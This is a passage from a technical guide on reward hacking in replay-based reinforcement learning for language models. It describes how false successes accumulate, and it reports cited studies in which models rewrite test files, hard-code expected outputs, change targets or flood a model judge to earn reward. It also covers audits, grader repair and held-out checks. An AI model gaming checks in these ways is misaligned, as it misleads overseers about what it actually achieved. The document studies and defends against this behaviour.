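3. Count *lost problems*, which the model solved at least five times out of 64 before training and now never solves. A problem with an unchanged success rate of 5/64 has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing lost.
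4. Test every 20 updates or so for the first 200, when most of the narrowing usually happens, and less often afterwards.
5. For every batch, log entropy on fresh rollouts, the covariance between log-probability and advantage, and the shares of groups that are all correct and all wrong. Log replayed rollouts separately, because they come from older policies.

The combination of signals suggests what to do:

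| What changes | Likely meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 rises, pass@16 falls and more problems are lost | The policy is narrowing | Make fewer updates per batch, or stop replaying likely successes |
| Entropy falls, but pass@16 and lost problems hold steady | The model is more certain without having lost solutions | Continue, and keep testing |
| Entropy rises and more answers are malformed | Entropy is exploding | Reduce the entropy bonus or the upper clipping limit |
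| Reward and pass@1 both fall suddenly | Training collapse | Check staleness and gradient norms |

If the model can no longer solve many problems it once solved, returning to an earlier checkpoint is usually better than continuing with a higher entropy bonus and waiting for rare successes. Stored correct answers to those problems can help the model relearn them, either replayed in training or used as prefixes for new attempts.

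## Detecting and preventing reward hacking when data is reused

When a grader accepts a wrong answer in on-policy training, the mistake affects one batch. The model has to write a similar answer again to earn the same reward. In a replay system, the stored answer keeps its reward, and the model can train on it many times. Methods that store only successes make this worse, because they discard the wrong answers that the grader rejected and keep the ones it accepted.

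### How false successes build up

Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem with probability $s$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.02(1-s)}{s+0.02(1-s)}$$

For 10,000 attempts at problems of each difficulty, this gives:

| Solve rate | True successes | False successes | False share of stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|
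| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |

The grader is equally reliable in every row, and the false share rises mainly because true successes become rare. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Real graders make more mistakes on some problems than on others, and their mistakes tend to repeat. For example, a program that passes a fixed set of tests by printing the expected outputs will pass every time.

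Several replay methods deliberately favour hard problems, where the largest share of accepted answers is false. Joint advantages make this worse, because a stored success, even a false one, has the most influence when every fresh answer fails. PrefixRL could be especially exposed, because it needs one accepted answer to each of many problems that the model has failed hundreds of times. If the model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and the grader wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000, about half of the accepted answers would be false.

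Rules for dropping easy problems can also hide hacks. If a hack always works on a problem, ExGRPO's retirement rule would treat the problem as mastered and remove it from the buffer without anyone having checked the answers.

### The snowball effect

Zhan and colleagues noticed a related problem while developing ExGRPO. Their models put invalid code blocks into answers to mathematics problems, and the researchers traced this to high-entropy answers in the replay buffer. Many of these answers had a correct final result despite faulty reasoning. Replaying them repeatedly teaches the model systematic reasoning errors, which the researchers call a *snowball effect*.

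Their supporting data compares answers with and without code. Qwen3-32B judged whether the reasoning was sound:

| Problem difficulty | Sound reasoning, no code | Sound reasoning, with code | Entropy, no code | Entropy, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.4% | 61.9% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 64.7% | 54.5% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Hard | 56.1% | 47.4% | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Sound reasoning becomes less common as problems get harder, which is the direction the false-success calculation predicts. But these answers come from on-policy runs, so while they show that code, high entropy and faulty reasoning occur together, they don't show that replay spreads them.

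The judge's labels are also imperfect. In one example, the task is to determine whether two integers, $p$ and $q$, are even or odd. The high-entropy answer has a coefficient of 2,215 where the correct one is 21,895. It still reaches the right conclusion, because both coefficients are odd, and then adds invalid Python code as a check. The judge rejected this reasoning but accepted the low-entropy answer, which includes the false claim that $27q$ is always odd.

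ExGRPO's remedy is to select low-entropy answers. But choosing among a problem's stored answers at random gave an average accuracy of 46.3, almost the same as the 46.0 from always choosing the highest-entropy answer. If high-entropy answers did serious damage, always choosing them would probably have given much lower accuracy than choosing at random.

Low-entropy selection could even favour hacks, although no experiment here tests this. The rule would usually screen out a lucky guess, which tends to have high entropy, but a hack the model has already learned may be short, repetitive and very probable under the model. If the buffer holds five varied genuine solutions to a problem and one such hack, random selection would replay the hack one time in six, while low-entropy selection could replay it every time.

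### What the KL penalty does to hacks

The KL penalty doesn't distinguish true solutions from hacks. With reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy has the same form as in OAPL, but with the reference model in place of the behaviour policy:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes a true solution 10% of the time and a hack 2% of the time, and the grader gives both a reward of 1 and all other answers 0. With $\beta=0.5$, each accepted answer's probability is multiplied by $e^2\approx7.39$ before rescaling. The probabilities then sum to $0.12\times7.39+0.88\approx1.77$. Dividing by this sum, true solutions rise to $0.739/1.77\approx42\%$ and hacks to $0.148/1.77\approx8\%$.

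| | Reference model | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solutions | 10% | 42% | 83% |
| Hacks | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| Rejected answers | 88% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Hacks as a share of accepted answers | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The share of accepted answers that are hacks never changes, but weakening the penalty to 0.1 makes the model hack about eight times as often as it did before training. A stronger penalty reduces the number of both hacks and true solutions.

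Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the share of accepted answers that are false can rise when pooled over all prompts, even though it stays constant for each prompt. Suppose the training set has one problem from the top row of the false-success table and one from the bottom. Before training, false answers make up about 5.5% of all accepted answers, because most accepted answers come from the easy problem. If the model then learns to get accepted every time on both, the pooled share rises to about 34%. Reporting only the overall figure in an audit would make it look as if training had changed the mix of accepted answers, even though it hadn't on either problem.

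### Why real training departs from this optimum

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Li and colleagues studied this difference in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate every answer's probability exactly. They trained it on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem.

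The experiment varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Suppose the grader accepts 97 for $7\times8$ but rejects it on the other 63 problems. The model then gets a negative advantage whenever it writes 97 on those problems. Because the weights are shared, those updates also make 97 less likely on $7\times8$. If the grader accepts 97 on every problem, updates on the other problems reinforce it instead.

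The *hack fraction* is the share of the probability on accepted answers that goes to wrong ones. It averaged 12.8% before reinforcement learning. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, it fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the average hack fraction rose to 16.0% and accuracy reached only 84.0%. That rise is weak evidence by itself, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. The result was much clearer for GRPO with sampled answers, where the hack fraction rose by 66 points when the problems shared a wrong answer and fell by 10 points when each had its own.

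To check that shared weights caused the difference, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer had an effect.

In a simplified version of their theory, training on other problems makes a wrong answer more likely when the fraction of problems where it is accepted exceeds the model's overall pass rate. An answer accepted on half of the problems could therefore spread early in training and become rarer once the pass rate exceeds 50%. More generally, whether the wrong answer becomes more or less likely depends on how much of the model's probability for it falls on problems where it is accepted.

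This matters when deciding which grader errors to fix. In another experiment, the grader accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. Removing the shared answer eliminated as many errors as removing all the problem-specific ones, but it gave 98.7% true accuracy, compared with 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The grader's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference.

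A replay buffer that stores only successes might weaken the natural suppression of narrow hacks. That suppression comes from problems where the grader rejects the wrong answer, and the buffer leaves those answers out, though fresh failures would still provide some of it. This is an inference from the mechanism, because Li and colleagues did not use replay. They also planted the hacks during supervised training, so their experiment doesn't show how often models discover hacks that work across many prompts.

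They suggest that their result could explain why some earlier studies found that models merely inherit hacks while others found that reinforcement learning amplifies them. They haven't tested this explanation on the models in those studies.

### What happens when researchers remove the KL penalty

The KL penalty became common when developers trained mainly against learned reward models. In a study first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large gold model as the judge. Ackermann and colleagues, among others, later adopted this design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the study's main finding that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score. This happened in both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, where a system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

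Best-of-n sampling can find the reward model's mistakes by selecting high-scoring answers, without training the policy. A replay buffer that keeps only the highest-scoring answers makes a similar selection, so it could concentrate those mistakes before the trainer makes any updates.

A more recent comparison shows that the value of the penalty depends on the grader. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. One set of runs used rules to check the answer and its format. The other replaced the rule for correctness with a 1.5B language model, which saw the true answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. These are true accuracies on the test set:

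| Grader | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B model ended far below its starting accuracy. The penalty prevented that collapse, but with the rule-based grader it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points. The 1.5B results come from single runs, while the 0.5B results are averages of three.

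*Gradient regularisation* penalises large gradients instead of distance from a reference model. It assumes that many hacks sit at narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the answer would lose the points. In the 0.5B run with the model judge, the gradient norm rose as hacking began, so a rising norm is a useful warning sign. The method could still favour a hack that earns points across a broad range of answers. The tests also used only one update per batch, so the results may not carry over to replay.

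*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths using proxy and gold rewards. Most baselines still over-optimised. The paper argues that KL penalties may help only near the starting policy, because they limit how far the policy moves without identifying where the reward model is reliable.

In the multiplication experiment, a KL penalty did harm. When Li and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 0.3 in the setting where each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the hack fraction stayed at its starting level instead of falling, and true accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the model close to the reference model's mix of true solutions and hacks, which ordinary training would have improved.

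Old data makes the KL penalty harder to apply. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested four versions of the penalty in asynchronous training at a lag setting of ten. Training was stable with the version in GRPO's loss and with one that subtracts a simple log-ratio from the reward. It was unstable with the other two and with no penalty. All four versions give biased gradients for the whole-response KL divergence when the data is off-policy. The experiment measured stability and test performance, so it doesn't show which version best prevents reward hacking.

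Measuring KL divergence on fresh rollouts, as HyPO does, is probably safest for a replay system, because old rollouts may contain no examples of a new hack.

### Hacks that enter through stored examples

The closest evidence on contaminated buffers comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives the problem and the test in separate Python files and can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass. A separate check of the original problem measures true success, but the model never trains on that result.

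The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks, which the model produced without being asked to. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a real solution, which fits the expectation that false successes concentrate on hard problems.

Without fine-tuning on these solutions, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After five passes of fine-tuning on them, several of the other six did too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training and above 96% in the final evaluation. Contamination doesn't always have this effect. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and some smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time.

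A second experiment kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that were hacks. Models usually began hacking sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the final hacking rate was about 80% at all three shares, so a lower share delayed hacking but did not prevent it.

The stored examples also affected which hack the model used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target. The fine-tuned model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token and 85.0% when it sampled more freely. The hack had become its most likely response, which makes it more plausible that a low-entropy rule would select such answers for replay.

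The reward hacking also appeared outside the original task. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. These solutions hard-coded expected outputs instead of rewriting a test file, so the model's reward hacking was not limited to one trick.

Removing all the hacks before fine-tuning worked best. The hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Reducing the reward for detected hacks during training held hacking below 20% and let true reward keep improving. Instructions not to tamper with the tests also led to less hacking, but the stricter version reduced true reward to zero.

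These results strongly support checking stored successes before reusing them, especially those from another model or a finished run, as in LUFFY and RLEP. The contamination rates may not apply to replay, because fine-tuning imitates every stored solution, while replay can limit the influence of old data through importance ratios, age limits and comparisons with fresh answers.

### The missing replay experiment

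Few, if any, published experiments seem to vary the amount of replay and measure its effect on both the grader's reward and true success. Studies of data reuse usually measure other outcomes. For example, *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) controls staleness carefully and reports held-out accuracy, entropy and gradient norms.

The claim that replay entrenches hacks is therefore an inference. It is plausible because replay trains the model on rewarded answers again, and repeated fine-tuning on a few hacks can make them common later. But replay could also slow hacking by keeping older, genuine solutions in training after the policy has begun to produce them less often. The outcome probably depends on when the hack first appears and what the buffer already contains.

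### Auditing stored successes

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards, probabilities and gradients logged during training cannot in general reveal whether accepted answers are correct. If two cases have the same model, grader and accepted answers, training produces the same logs in both, even if all those answers are correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. Signs such as a rising gradient norm can suggest where to look, but confirming a hack requires some other information about correctness.

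In one demonstration, a 0.5B model had to replace a sequence of digits. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After GRPO training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers fixed most of the problem. The researchers used the audit results to lower the probability of hacks, after removing the part of this correction that would directly change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so reducing hacks while preserving that growth favours correct answers. This raised correctness to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from auditing every accepted answer. The audits always gave the true label, which real reviewers may not manage.

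A buffer audit can be much smaller if it only needs to show whether there is a problem. If 1.2% of stored successes are hacks, a random sample of 50 has about a 55% chance of containing none, and a sample of 250 has about a 5% chance. The sample should cover every level of difficulty, because a pooled sample could consist mostly of easy problems and miss a high rate of false successes on hard ones. Checking frequently replayed answers more often also makes sense, since they have the most influence on training.

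Li and colleagues' results suggest looking for the same mistake across many prompts. In coding tasks, this could mean searching for similar hard-coded outputs or edits to test files, even if each problem has only one suspicious answer.

Querying a second reward model or judge can help, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that doing so during training takes extra memory and computation. Checking stored successes offline avoids keeping that model loaded during training. ExGRPO's largest buffer held about 202,000 answers, and its settings imply that the run generated around 700,000, so checking the final buffer once would take less than a third as many calls as checking every generated answer.

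### Repairing the grader and the buffer

When an audit finds false successes, the team should pause replay of similar answers and repair the grader. *Gaia2* (2026) describes such a repair for an agent benchmark. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to overwhelm a language-model judge by putting increasingly complex code into its tool calls. Adding a general style check stopped the exploit in later experiments.

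The developers tested their grader by altering action sequences known to be correct. Some changes preserved a correct solution and others broke it, so they knew which verdict to expect. A team repairing a replay system could add the hacks from its buffer to such a test set, along with genuine solutions that look unusual. Without the genuine solutions, the team might not notice that a stricter grader rejects too many valid answers along with the hacks.

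Next, the team should re-score the whole buffer with the repaired grader, including any stored failures. No experiment here tests this step, but it follows from how the advantages work. Suppose a group of eight has two accepted answers, one genuine and one false. Both originally have an advantage of +1.73. Once the false success gets a reward of 0, the group has one success and seven failures:

| Stored answer | Old advantage | New advantage |
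|---|---|---|
| Genuine success | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| False success | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Other failures | −0.58 | −0.38 |

Changing only the false answer's reward would leave seven incorrect advantages in the buffer. The team should also recalculate success rates and sampling priorities, and return any problem the model "solved" only through hacks to the sampling pool. For coding agents, re-scoring may require the text, the final files and the original test environment, so the system has to save all three from the start. A team using a reward model should re-score its buffer whenever it retrains the model, because the old scores may come from an older version.

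The simplest way to handle confirmed false successes is to remove them from the replay data. This is essential for methods that replay only successes. A method that also uses failures could keep the false successes with corrected rewards, but it would need a safeguard, such as TOPR's tapered weights, against lowering the probability of old failures indefinitely. If the team can't tell whether an answer is genuine, leaving it out of replay usually loses little, because the current model can attempt the problem again.

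### Checking whether the repair worked

Purging a replay buffer doesn't remove what the model has already learned, so the team should have the model answer held-out problems and score these new answers with both the training grader and a separate *held-out grader*. The held-out grader could use hidden tests, human review or a stronger model, provided that the team never uses its scores as rewards or to select data for replay.

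The change in the gap between the two graders' pass rates matters more than its size at any one time. Suppose the training grader's pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, while the held-out grader's rises only from 58% to 59%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 21, which suggests that most of the apparent improvement isn't real.

Someone should still inspect the answers on which the graders disagree. Khalifa and colleagues warn that an answer can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an ordinary programming error. They used another model to identify deliberate exploitation of the tests, and its judgments showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

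To find out whether replay contributed to reward hacking, the team can compare runs with and without replay. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same grader, and the team should measure the held-out gap at similar levels of training reward. Comparing the runs only at the same training step could make replay look safer just because it slowed learning.

If the gap remains after the repair, returning to a checkpoint from before the gap began to grow is usually better than continuing with a clean buffer. If no such checkpoint exists, the team can keep generating fresh answers and penalise the hacks it can now detect. The team should resume replay only after new audits show that the answers entering the buffer are genuine.
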